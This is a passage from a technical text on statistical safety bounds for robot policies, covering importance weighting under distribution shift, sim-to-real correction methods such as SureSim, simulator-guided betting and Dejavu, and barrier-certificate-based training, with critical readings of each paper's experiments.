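A shift in start states is easier to correct than a shift in behaviour. With the same policy and the same physics, the action and transition probabilities all cancel, and the importance weight of the whole rollout is

w = μ′(s₀)/μ(s₀),

where s₀ is its start state. For a change in the mix of buildings, the weight is the ratio of the building's probabilities. Either way there is one factor per episode, whether the episode has 20 steps or 2,000.

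Suppose 150 of the robot's 3,000 test runs (5%) began in hard start states facing the hazard zone, and 20% of runs at the customer's site will. Hard runs get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and easy runs a weight of 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. If all 3,000 test runs were clean, multiplying by the larger weight raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.4%.

Statisticians often summarize the cost of uneven weights as an effective sample size,

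N_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²,

which is roughly the number of unweighted runs that would estimate an average equally well. Here it is 2,036. If instead the policy had changed, and the weight at each of the 20 steps were as uneven as this one, the effective sample size would be about 1.3.

The rule of 3 is unreliable when applied to the effective sample size of 2,036, which would give a limit of 0.15%. Suppose hard starts fail 1% of the time and easy starts never do. The violation probability at the site is then 0.2%, but 150 hard runs would all be clean with probability 22%, so the supposed 95% limit would be too low in 22% of campaigns. The effective sample size is a reasonable guide when failures are unrelated to the weights, but here they are related because failures are more common from hard starts.

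If the record contains violations, the limit for the site can depend on which start states led to them. If six of the 3,000 runs had violations, multiplying the overall limit by the largest ratio gives 1.6% at the site, whichever states those runs began in. Bounding hard and easy starts separately, with a 2.5% error allowance for each, gives 0.85% if all six runs began in easy states and 1.8% if all six began in hard ones.

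### When the weights are estimates

The engineers set the 5% share of hard starts in testing, but they may have to estimate the 20% share at the customer's site. Suppose they observed 100 starts there and 20 were hard. At 97.5% confidence, the true share could be as high as 29%, which raises the weight from 4 to 5.8. They must also compute the test limit at 97.5% confidence to keep 95% overall. If the test had no failures, the limit at the site is 0.72%, nearly double the 0.4% for a known share. Observing a few hundred more starts would remove much of the difference without any more robot runs.

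When start states vary continuously, engineers usually have to estimate a weight function, for example by training a classifier to tell test starts from site starts. How much the limit rises depends on what they know about the error in that estimate. If no true weight is more than 10% above its estimate, a limit of 0.4% rises to at most 0.44%. If they know only that the weights are off by 0.01 on average, they have to add a percentage point to the limit, because all of the error could fall on the violating rollouts.

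Weighting "hard starts" is also valid only if hard starts at the site resemble those in testing. If the test runs began a metre from the hazard zone and the customer's robots begin 20 cm from it, reweighting the test runs cannot correct for the difference.

### A range of possible mixtures

Often the engineers know only that the share of hard starts will lie in some range. *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) studies this problem for classifiers. Its algorithms train a model on part of the data and use the rest to compute an upper bound on how unsafe the model is. If the bound is too high, they return no model.

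He assumed that the proportions of groups in the population may change after deployment, while each group stays the same internally. For known new proportions, he weighted each observation according to its group. For unknown proportions, the user specifies a set Q of mixtures that should contain the true one, and the algorithm searches Q for the mixture with the highest upper limit. This needs no correction for trying many mixtures, because the highest limit is at least as large as the true mixture's limit, which is correct with the stated confidence.

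The same reasoning applies to the robot's rollouts. If hard starts will make up between 5% and 30% of runs, the worst case is 30%, which gives a weight of 6 and a limit of 0.6%. The engineers can also get a limit that holds for any share of hard starts by certifying hard and easy starts separately. With 150 clean hard runs and 2,850 clean easy runs, the limits are 2.4% for hard starts and 0.13% for easy ones, so no mixture of the two can exceed 2.4%. If several customers have different mixtures, the 95% applies to each customer separately unless the engineers use limits like these, which hold for all mixtures at once.

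Giguere tested his algorithms on records of 43,303 university applicants. The models predicted from nine entrance exam scores whether a student's grade average was above 3.0, and "unsafe" meant treating men and women too differently under one of five definitions of fairness. The test allowed the mix of races to change after deployment. A group with share p could have any new share from 0.7p to 0.7p plus 30 percentage points, so a group of 5% could grow to 33.5%, giving each of its members a weight of 6.7. For each trained model, he searched this range for the mix that made the model most unfair.

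Standard algorithms produced models that were safe on the original population but frequently unsafe after the shift. Models from the new algorithms stayed safe, but the versions that used Hoeffding's inequality never returned a model at all. Versions based on Student's t-test returned models once they had enough data, but these models were less accurate, and the test's confidence level is only approximate. Each setting had 25 trials, which support only an 11% limit on the failure rate even if none fail. The experiment therefore shows a large improvement over the standard algorithms but does not confirm the 5% target.

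He also treated shifts that no single group variable explains, using a limit on the KL divergence between training and deployment. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a violation, his starting inequality gives the same number as the KL conversion used earlier for the robot. His experiments all concern supervised learning, where a model's decision does not affect the next observation. The weighting also applies to reinforcement learning if each whole rollout counts as one observation and the policy and physics stay fixed.

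### Five tests on a robot arm

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety limit under several shifts for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In its setup, the policy proposes a short sequence of movements, and a program adds random noise to it to make several variants (eight in the main tests). A scoring function picks one for the robot to execute. The standard deviation of the noise is σ, so a larger σ spreads the variants further from the original proposal.

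All the variants may be unsafe. BOKBO therefore adds a learned predictor of violations and lets the robot act only if the predicted risk is below a threshold, which is set on separate calibration data. A violation usually meant pressing harder than a limit based on expert demonstrations of the same task. The target was a violation rate of at most 5% among executed decisions. In a simulated suite of ten pick-and-place tasks, the rate without the threshold was 8.6%.

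The calibration data used σ values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Singh and colleagues repeatedly split their data into training, calibration and test sets and reported the median violation rate among executed decisions.

| Test condition | Median violation rate | Splits that met the 5% target | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Different temperature setting for the suite | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
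| Five objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| A different suite, testing spatial reasoning | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| σ = 0.25 | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

The paper's summary lists four shifts under which the limit held, but one of them is the unshifted baseline. In the other three, the median stayed under 5% partly because the robot acted less often. With σ at 0.25, it acted more often than in the baseline and its violation rate was three times as high, so the predictor evidently did not detect the added danger.

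The rate passed the target as soon as σ left the calibrated range, rising from 4.4% at 0.20 to 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range than planned for deployment, which is easy for σ because engineers choose it.

A σ of 0.25 is outside the support of the calibration data (the set of conditions that can occur there), so no reweighting of the calibration runs can represent it. The noise is normally distributed, so any movement possible at σ = 0.25 is also possible at 0.20, but this overlap is of little use in practice because the weights vary too much for the amount of data. Each proposed sequence consists of 56 numbers. The mean square of the weight for going from 0.20 to 0.25 is about 1.21 for one number and about 42,000 for all 56, while the study's largest calibration sets had only 375 decisions.

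But the five unfamiliar objects were also missing from the calibration data, and their median stayed under 5%. The guarantee no longer applies outside the support of the calibration data, and the resulting rate depends on whether the new conditions are more dangerous and whether the predictor detects the added danger. In another test, Singh and colleagues trained the predictor on seven tasks and evaluated it on the other three. The median rates were 5.2% for tomato sauce, 5.7% for milk and 9.4% for ketchup. They say the bound held on two of the three tasks, although all three medians are above 5%.

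Even without a shift, 14% of the splits missed the target, partly because the threshold rule limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot executes 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on that share allows up to 6.4% of executed decisions to be unsafe.

Another reason is that the rule averages over tasks, so good results on easy tasks can offset bad results on hard ones. With a single threshold and a larger dataset, the ketchup task met the target in only 71% of splits. Setting a threshold for each task raised the figure for the worst task to 93%, but reduced the share of decisions executed from 80% to 74%. A limit that holds for every task also holds for any mixture of those tasks, and for a customer who handles only ketchup. All of these tests took place in simulation, and Singh and colleagues leave open whether the resulting force limits carry over to a real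 arm.

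## Using real trials in place of an assumed gap

Engineers can run a simulated robot thousands of times overnight, but those runs only give an upper bound on how often it breaks a safety rule in the simulator. To extend the bound to the real robot, they must either assume how large the sim-to-real gap is or estimate it from real trials.

### Assuming the size of the gap

Confidence in the bound fell to 45% when the robot's violation probability rose from 0.02% in testing to 0.12% at the customer's site. Suppose the 3,000 test rollouts ran in a simulator, where the probability is again 0.02%. The same calculation, from Vincent and colleagues, shows how confidence falls as the gap between the simulated and real probabilities grows. The middle column gives the smallest number of simulated violations that would raise the certified limit to the real probability.

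| Gap in percentage points | Simulated violations needed | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 45% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 2% |

The bound still holds under the smallest gap because even a clean campaign gives a limit of 0.1%, which is above the real rate of 0.07%. The limit is that high only because the sample is small. With 30,000 simulated rollouts, it would usually be much closer to 0.02%, and the same gap would reduce the confidence to below 1%. More simulation therefore makes a bound that ignores the gap less reliable. The worst case is a simulator that cannot produce the violation, perhaps because its floor is never slippery. Every campaign is then clean, and any gap above 0.1 percentage points reduces the confidence to zero.

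To restore the stated confidence, Vincent and colleagues assume a maximum gap, α, and build a bound that holds for any gap up to that size. For a violation probability, they add α to the bound, which is why an α of one percentage point raised it from 0.1% to 1.1%. For a quantile of cost, they bound a higher quantile, so with an α of ten percentage points they bound the 80th percentile instead of the 70th. For an expected cost, they assign an extra probability of α to the largest possible cost. With an α of one percentage point, the robot's bound rises from 0.45 unsafe steps per rollout to 0.65.

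Researchers tested the violation bound on a simulated four-legged robot that failed if its body left a set height range. They varied the spread of its starting positions and built bounds that tolerated increases in failure probability of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. When the actual increase was within the tolerance, the bound held at least as often as promised. But the "real" robot was the same simulator with a different setting, so they could measure its failure probability with 10,000 rollouts, which would be expensive on a physical robot.

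The bound is invalid if the assumed gap α is too small, and loose if α is cautious. Supporting a particular α also takes many real runs. If the simulator almost never shows a violation, the gap between the simulated and real violation probabilities is practically the same as the real probability. The engineers would need 299 real runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the gap is at most one percentage point. Those runs alone limit the real robot's violation probability to 1% at that confidence, which is lower than the 1.1% from adding α to the simulation bound.

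### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real trials to measure the simulator's average error. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in simulation with the same object in the same position. It also runs many simulated trials that have no real counterpart. If Y is the real score in an environment and f the simulated score, the estimate of the real average is

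(average of Y − f over the paired trials) + (average of f over all simulated trials).

The first term corrects the second, and the approach is an application of a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

For example, an early version of the robot might break the rule in 4% of 10,000 simulated rooms. The engineers then build another 200 rooms, each both in reality and in simulation. The robot breaks the rule in 12 of the real rooms and 10 of their simulated copies, a difference of one percentage point. Adding that difference to the original 4% gives a corrected estimate of about 5%.

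That estimate is more precise when the simulated and real violations occur in the same rooms. If nine rooms have a violation in both versions, the outcomes differ in only four rooms and the standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.7 points from the 200 real runs alone. If only two rooms have a violation in both, the outcomes differ in 18 rooms and the standard error rises to 2.1 points, so the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

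The correction narrows the interval only if Y − f varies less than Y. For this, the correlation between real and simulated scores must exceed σ_f/(2σ_Y), where σ_Y is the standard deviation of the real scores and σ_f is that of the simulated scores. If the two standard deviations are equal, the correlation must exceed 0.5. A constant error in f has no effect, because the first term removes it.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each analysis used 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated objects. The scores gave partial credit, such as when the robot grasped an object but didn't place it correctly. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the simulated score over 20 slightly different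 positions for each real one.

They evaluated two policies. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. It had learned only to move a tomato. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Experiment | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − f | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
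| Diffusion policy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so matching this without a simulator would take about 82 real trials instead of 60. Judging by the variances, a very large sample with unlimited simulation could save nearly half of the real trials. In this experiment, however, more simulation could not have narrowed the interval much, because the 60 paired trials limit how precisely the correction is known.

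The last row is closest to a safety test. A policy that nearly always succeeds leaves little variation for a simulator to predict, and the simulator's errors then add noise. The same problem affects a violation bound. If the simulator shows no violations, f is always zero and the correction is just the real violation rate. After 300 paired trials with no violations, the upper limit on that rate is still about 1%, however many simulated runs the engineers add.

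SureSim's guarantee also requires the paired and extra environments to come from the same distribution, but in these experiments the extra objects came from a separate online collection. With four starting positions, π₀'s average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.83. Some of that difference may be due to chance, but if the extra objects are harder, the paired trials cannot correct for that.

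### Betting against a violation probability

SureSim computes its intervals with a betting-based method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas published in 2024. The same method produces confidence sequences, the bounds that let engineers stop testing at any time.

To test whether the violation probability could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each run before it happens. Let y be 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it is clean. Each run multiplies the gambler's wealth by

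1 + λ(m − y),

where λ is the stake. With a positive stake, the gambler wins a little on every clean run and loses much more on a violation. The gambler may choose a new stake before each run, using everything seen so far, but must never risk a negative wealth. The largest positive stake is therefore 1/(1 − m).

If m is the true violation probability, y equals m on average, so the expected wealth stays at 1 and the game is fair. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why for δ = 0.05, suppose that many gamblers play independently and each stops on reaching 20. Their average wealth is still 1 and nobody has less than zero, so in the long run no more than one in 20 can have reached 20.

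The engineers can therefore reject m as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting the true value. They play the game for every value of m on the same real runs, and the highest value they have not rejected is the upper bound. Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence of runs, so the bound is valid after every run.

With the largest stake, each clean run multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m), so the wealth reaches 20 after N clean runs if (1 − m)^N is at most 0.05. This is the clean-sample formula, and for m = 1% it takes 299 runs. But one violation reduces the wealth to zero, and the gambler can never reject 1% after that.

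Smaller stakes prevent a single violation from wiping out the wealth. At half the largest stake, rejecting a 1% violation rate takes 595 clean runs, but a violation only halves the wealth, and about 138 more clean runs make up the loss. The best stake depends on the true mean and variance of the outcomes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas estimate both from earlier runs, so the first stakes are based on very little data.

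### Letting simulators choose the stakes

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, fill this gap with simulators. They start with a bank of simulators, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the real outcome. Before each real run, their algorithm averages these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted earlier real outcomes well. If the averaged mean and variance are μ̂ and v, the stake against a candidate value m is

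λ = (m − μ̂)/(v + (m − μ̂)²),

or a fixed fraction of this, with a cap that keeps the wealth positive. The algorithm then observes the real run, updates the wealth and adjusts the weights of the simulators.

Simulated runs affect the wealth only through the stakes. If m is the true value, the game is fair whatever stakes are chosen from the simulations, so a bad simulator can make the interval wider than necessary but not invalid.

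Suppose the robot's real violation probability is 1% and the engineers are testing whether it could be 10%. If the simulators predict 1%, the algorithm bets almost the largest possible amount on clean runs, and about 29 clean runs are enough to reject 10%. If the only simulator predicts 20%, the algorithm bets on violations instead and loses about 6% of its wealth on each clean run. It will probably never reject 10%, so the upper bound will stay too high. If the bank held several simulators, clean runs would gradually shift weight towards those with lower predictions.

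Chen and Weng prove two results about how far the wealth can fall behind that of a gambler who knows the true mean and variance. A large bank works well if at least one of its simulators is close to the truth, and the extra shortfall from having to find that simulator grows only with the logarithm of the bank's size. A small bank can learn faster if one accurate simulator is clearly better than the rest. A simulator whose scores are always exactly ten points too high gives this algorithm the wrong mean, although it is ideal for SureSim.

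The experiments covered synthetic data and three physical robots. A humanoid followed speed commands from a joystick, a wheeled robot with an arm located small targets, and a four-legged robot kept its balance when a 500-gram steel ball hit it. Chen and Weng compared their method's average interval width at 95% confidence with those of nine baselines.

| Number of real trials | Average reduction in width |
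|---|---|
| All sample sizes tested | 51.6% ± 16% |
| Up to 50 | 37.3% ± 12% |
| Up to 30 | 32.3% ± 8% |
| Up to 10 | 10% ± 3% |

These averages exclude SureSim, which applied only to the humanoid task because the other data had no paired simulations, and two classical tests that have no coverage guarantee for this kind of data. One of those tests, the t-test, was the only method that sometimes gave narrower intervals. A deliberately biased bank of seven synthetic simulators still reduced the average width by 22.9%, but with a spread of ±60%, so its benefit was much less dependable.

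For the wheeled and four-legged robots, the "simulators" were probability distributions with various means and variances, and contained no model of a robot. The largest bank had 756 of them. Much of the improvement therefore came from better betting rather than from knowledge of the physics. On the humanoid task, three versions of a physics simulator performed about as well as the much larger synthetic banks, and narrowed the interval faster in the first trials.

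Simulators can't tighten the bound when the real runs are all clean (free of violations), because each clean run can multiply the wealth by at most 1/(1 − m), even with perfect simulators. After 30 clean real runs, the upper limit on the violation probability is at least 9.5%, the same value the clean-sample formula gives. Simulators can help when some real runs contain violations or when the outcome is a graded score, such as the distance to an obstacle.

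### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

SureSim and the method of Chen and Weng both require real trials of the policy under evaluation, and those trials may be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess's Dejavu trains each new policy in a simulator, then tests it using only real trajectories from a safe policy already in use. The new policy moves to the real system only if it passes.

For each recorded trajectory, the test estimates what the cost would have been under the candidate:

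X = Σ (from t = 0 to H − 1) γ^t · min(ρ_t, ρ_max) · c_t.

Here c_t is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor and H is the number of recorded steps. The importance weight ρ_t is the product of the action-probability ratios up to step t. The formula clips this weight at ρ_max, which was about 2.7 in the experiments, to limit its variance.

A betting bound turns the values of X into an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost. Dejavu adds an allowance for costs after step H and promotes the candidate if the total is within the cost limit. Otherwise it collects more trajectories from the old policy and checks again, up to a maximum number. It also stops early if the candidate is unlikely to pass.

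Dejavu caps the whole product instead of each step's ratio, so ratios above and below 1 can offset each other before the cap takes effect. This matters for safety because if Dejavu capped each ratio at 1, as some reinforcement learning algorithms do, the estimate could never exceed the old policy's cost. It would miss all the additional cost of a more dangerous candidate.

The simulator's quality affects only how much real data the test needs. If the simulator makes candidates look too safe, training in it will produce some that fail the test and others that barely meet the limit. By the simulation lemma, the larger the sim-to-real gap, the less certain it is that a candidate with a low simulated cost has a real cost safely below the limit. When the variance of X dominates, halving the distance between the real cost and the limit roughly quadruples the data required. To keep the weights close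 to 1, training also penalizes candidates for moving far from the current policy.

### One error budget for all updates

If a company allows each of 20 updates a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe policy, the chances add up to 100%, so the combined bound guarantees nothing. Dejavu instead divides a fixed total chance of error among all future tests. In the experiments this total was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. One simple way to divide the total is to give successive tests 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of it, because these fractions never add up to more than 1.

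With this simple division, later tests would have almost no error allowance and need ever more data. Dejavu therefore passes a successful test's allowance on to the next test. This doesn't increase the total risk, because a test that has promoted a safe policy can no longer promote an unsafe one. During an unbroken run of promotions, the allowance per test approaches 4.8% instead of zero.

When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the recorded trajectories to test the next one. It sets the allowances for all possible tests before collecting those trajectories. The training process must not use the trajectories or the test results, because it could then learn to propose policies that only look safe on that sample.

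The resulting guarantee covers every policy the system will ever deploy. In the experiments, if the assumptions held, there was at least a 90% probability that none of these policies would have an expected discounted cost above the limit.

### Dejavu's three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on a two-legged runner with a speed limit, an agent that had to reach a goal among 16 hazards, and a grid of slippery ice. In each case, the "real" environment was also a simulation. They made the training simulator too optimistic. On the ice, for example, moves succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30–40% in the "real" environment. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

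| Method | How it changes the deployed policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation, then tests on the old policy's data | Met its safety target, with more reward than the other safe methods |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Proposes and tests policies using real data | Safe, but improved very little |
| SPiDR | Trains in varied simulators with a penalty for disagreement, then deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
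| Constrained policy optimization | Trains directly in the real environment | Highest reward, but often exceeded the cost limit |

In the comparison with SPiDR, Dejavu used an average of 9.6 million real steps on the running task, while SPiDR used no real data during the main runs. But Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty separately for each real environment and did not count the data from that tuning.

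Dejavu needs so much data partly because the range of possible scores is wide. On the running task, the cost limit was 5, but a single weighted trajectory could score up to 272. Even if every recorded trajectory had zero cost, the first candidate would need at least 427 trajectories of 1,000 steps to pass. Tangri and Calliess call sample efficiency the method's main limitation.

The experiments also violated the theorem's assumption that no weight exceeds the cap. The average retained mass, which would be 1 if the cap never took effect, was 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the agent among hazards and 0.98 on the ice. If the runner's retained mass had been 0.80 at every step, the test could have underestimated the expected cost by up to 20, four times the limit. The actual error was probably much smaller, because an error of 20 would require the highest possible cost wherever the cap removed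 weight. The low observed costs are good evidence that the method worked in these environments, but the formal guarantee did not cover them. Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 90% target, because even with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 14%.

Dejavu also assumes that trajectories are independent, that their start-state distribution stays the same and that the real dynamics do not change. Trajectories may not be independent if a robot works all day without being reset. Polishing the floor changes the dynamics, so trajectories recorded beforehand no longer reflect them.

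Finally, the guarantee limits expected discounted cost, and the three limits were 5, 8 and 1.4. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a limit above 1 allows a violation in every episode. To bound the probability of a violation instead, engineers could assign a cost of 1 to only the first violation, fix the episode length and remove the discount. The expected cost would then equal that probability. If no weight exceeds 2.7 and the old policy's runs contain no violations, certifying with 95% confidence that a new policy's violation probability is at most 1% would take about 810 runs with the largest stake. Dejavu caps its stakes at half the largest, which raises the requirement to about 1,620 runs.

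### Choosing between the methods

If the engineers can safely run the new policy on the real robot and expect no violations, real trials alone give as low a limit as either method that adds simulation. Simulators are more useful for policies that sometimes fail, or for graded measures of safety. Dejavu is for cases where even the first real run of a new policy could cause harm. An assumed gap may be the only option before any real data exist, but the engineers should treat the resulting limit as conditional on that assumption.

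| Method | What it needs | What breaks it | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed gap (Vincent and colleagues) | Simulated runs and a maximum rise in the violation probability | A real gap larger than the assumed one | An upper limit that includes the whole assumed gap |
| Real trials alone | Independent real runs of the new policy | Deployment conditions that differ from the trials | An upper limit of about 3/N after N clean runs |
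| SureSim (Badithela and colleagues) | Real trials with matching simulations, plus many extra simulations | Extra environments from a different distribution, or unrepresentative real trials | An interval for the average real score, narrower if the simulator predicts individual outcomes |
| Simulator-guided betting (Chen and Weng) | Real trials of the new policy and a bank of simulators | Dependent or unrepresentative real trials | An interval that is valid at any stopping time, with a width that depends on the simulators |
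| Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) | Real data from a safe policy that sometimes takes every action the new one might take | Weights above the cap, dependent trajectories or changing dynamics | A decision to promote or refuse each policy, with one confidence level for all updates |

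## Training in the states where the bound is wide

When a bound is too loose to be useful, engineers can collect more data, or they can train the robot further in the situations where its safety is most in doubt. Prashant and Easwaran take the second approach. They use barrier certificates to find those situations, then continue training from start states that lead to them.

### Barrier certificates learned from rollouts

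A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a number. The states where B is zero or more form the barrier region. Every start state must lie in the region, and from any state in the region, every possible next state must lie in it too. The agent therefore never leaves the region. If the region contains no unsafe states, the agent is safe for as long as it runs.

Checking the second condition exactly requires the transition kernel. *Probably approximate safety verification of hybrid dynamical systems* replaces the exact check with a check on independently sampled states, so its guarantee has an error probability and a confidence level. In *PAS*, Singh and Easwaran (2024) applied this idea to reinforcement learning policies with unknown dynamics, using whole rollouts from a simulator as samples.

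The PAS certificate is linear, so if a robot's state is its position on the floor, the edge of the region is a straight line. The algorithm starts with a region around the start states and runs the policy N times. It discards the k rollouts whose total cost exceeds a threshold. Among the steps in the remaining rollouts that begin inside the region, it finds the one that ends at the lowest value of B. It then adjusts the line to raise that value, and repeats.

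Singh and Easwaran tested a well-trained policy and a less-trained one on each of three simulated tasks. They used 10,000 rollouts and a confidence level of 99.999%.

| Task and policy | Violation bound | Unsafe states counted inside the barrier region |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, less trained | 66.7% | 54,641 |
| Navigation, well trained | 0.3% | 2,431 |
| Mountain car, less trained | 69.7% | 11,218 |
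| Mountain car, well trained | 17.6% | 9,433 |
| Cart-pole, less trained | 85.9% | 16,287 |
| Cart-pole, well trained | 1.6% | 783 |

The bounds clearly separate the good policies from the bad ones, but all six barrier regions contain unsafe states, because a rollout can pass briefly through an unsafe state and stay under the cost threshold. On the mountain car, the two regions contain similar numbers of unsafe states, although one bound is four times the other. An engineer therefore can't assume that every state in a PAS region is safe.

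The shape of the region also has no effect on the bound, which depends only on N, k and the confidence. In one test, Singh and Easwaran discarded only 100 of the less-trained navigation policy's violating rollouts and set k = 100, which made the policy appear very safe. They note that results with too small a k are incorrect. With the strictest cost threshold, the true k was about 8,000 and the certified probability of safe behaviour was only about 20%.

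### A strict certificate and a generous one

Prashant and Easwaran build two certificates from the same rollouts. The strict one grows outwards from the start states, and the generous one starts with almost the whole state space and shrinks inwards. They assume that the strict region lies inside the generous one, and call the states between the two boundaries "tentatively unsafe". For the wheeled robot, the strict region might end half a metre from the hazard zone and the generous one 10 cm away. The robot needs more practice in the strip between them.

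Their agents receive images, and a linear function of raw pixels would predict safety poorly, so the researchers train a variational autoencoder. This neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the image. Similar images get similar lists, so a linear boundary between lists can separate different kinds of situation.

In the first phase, they train a policy with PPO for 100,000 episodes and update the autoencoder after each one. They then run the policy 1,000 times, build the two certificates and compute a bound for each, ε₁ for the strict one and ε₂ for the generous one.

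To prepare the second phase, they collect the compressed states that lie between the two boundaries, add random points close to them, and decode them all into images. They search for rollouts that contain the decoded states and record where those rollouts began. The agent then trains for another 100,000 episodes, starting only from those recorded states, and they compute both bounds again.

If the simulator can start in any state, an expert could instead place the agent directly in the strip. Prashant and Easwaran expect this to need fewer episodes, but few complex simulators allow it. They report a single set of results for both variants.

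### The formula for ε

Both bounds come from the same formula. If d is the number of adjustable parameters in a certificate, then

ε = (1/N) · (k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))).

The formula is based on a theorem in Campi and Garatti's *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2011) about designs that ignore some of the sampled cases. Ignoring cases improves the design but raises its violation bound. In one of their examples, a band around a curve has to cover 2,000 data points. Dropping 90 points narrows the band from 6.08 to 2.06 but raises the bound on the share of new points that fall outside it from 1.7% to 9.7%.

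A designer who can choose which cases to ignore is more likely to end up with a bad design that looks good. To allow for this, the theorem multiplies the error probability by C(k + d − 1, k), which grows quickly with d. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020) show in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* that this factor is unnecessary if the designer removes cases in batches by a set procedure. Prashant and Easwaran's formula also leaves out the factor, but their algorithm does not follow that procedure.

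The table shows how much the choice of formula matters for 100 violations in 1,000 rollouts, a certificate with five parameters and 99.9% confidence.

| Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, for the policy alone | 13.2% |
| Romao and colleagues, with removal in batches | 13.7% |
| Prashant and Easwaran | 14.2% |
| Campi and Garatti's general theorem | 17.5% |

Clopper–Pearson gives the lowest limit because the policy is fixed before the test and the certificate's parameters don't affect whether a rollout breaks the rule. Engineers therefore don't need a barrier certificate to bound the violation probability, but it is useful for deciding which states to train in.

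Another problem with the formula is that Campi and Garatti's theorem requires convex constraints, which means that a blend of two acceptable designs must also be acceptable. The barrier condition is not convex, even with a linear B. For example, one boundary may be acceptable because it leaves a state outside the region, and another because it includes both that state and the next one. A boundary halfway between them can include the first state but not the second, which violates the condition.

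The formula also gives too low a limit when violations are rare. For 1,000 rollouts without violations and a certificate with two parameters, it gives 0.47% at 99.9% confidence, but even a fixed policy with the same record has a limit of 0.69%. The formula in PAS has additional ln(1/δ) terms that prevent this. These terms make little difference at the much higher violation rates in the 2026 experiments.

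### Results on Ant and CartPole

Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. They used N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, and averaged the results over several random seeds. For comparison, they continued training the first-phase policy with six other methods.

| Second-phase training | Ant: ε₁, ε₂ | Gap | CartPole: ε₁, ε₂ | Gap |
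|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (end of first phase) | 0.11, 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.21, 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Start states that lead to the strip | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.05 |
| More PPO | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21, 0.43 | 0.22 |
| PPO with 20% random actions | 0.22, 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19, 0.52 | 0.33 |
| PPO with noise added to transitions | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.39 |
| CoDE, which generates training environments | 0.08, 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.14 |
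| Genetic curriculum | 0.14, 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.06, 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09, 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10, 0.19 | 0.09 |

The new method has the smallest gap and the lowest ε₂ on both tasks. The same number of additional PPO episodes left ε₂ above 0.4, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement, and the choice of training situations evidently matters. Curriculum adversarial training, which exposes the agent to increasingly difficult disturbances, came closest to the new method. Prashant and Easwaran give no spread across seeds, so the difference on CartPole between 0.19 for curriculum adversarial training and 0.15 for the new method could be due to chance.

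Adding noise to the transitions widened the gap on both tasks. It also gave the lowest reward in the comparison, 0.74 on Ant and 0.62 on CartPole. The new method reached 0.94 and 0.96. Random disturbances make training harder in every state, including those where the agent was already safe.

### Where the gap comes from

Prashant and Easwaran describe ε₁ and ε₂ as lower and upper bounds on the violation probability. If 130 of 1,000 rollouts break the rule, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval at 99.9% confidence runs from 9.7% to 16.8%, so it is about 0.07 wide. The first-phase gaps are about four times as wide. The final CartPole gap of 0.05 is narrower than sampling error alone should allow, since an interval of that width around an observed rate of 12.5% would have only about 98% confidence.

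The formula always adds a margin to the observed rate k/N, so both bounds are upper limits and the pair is not an ordinary confidence interval. Both bounds use the same N, δ and d, so they can differ only if the two certificates have different values of k.

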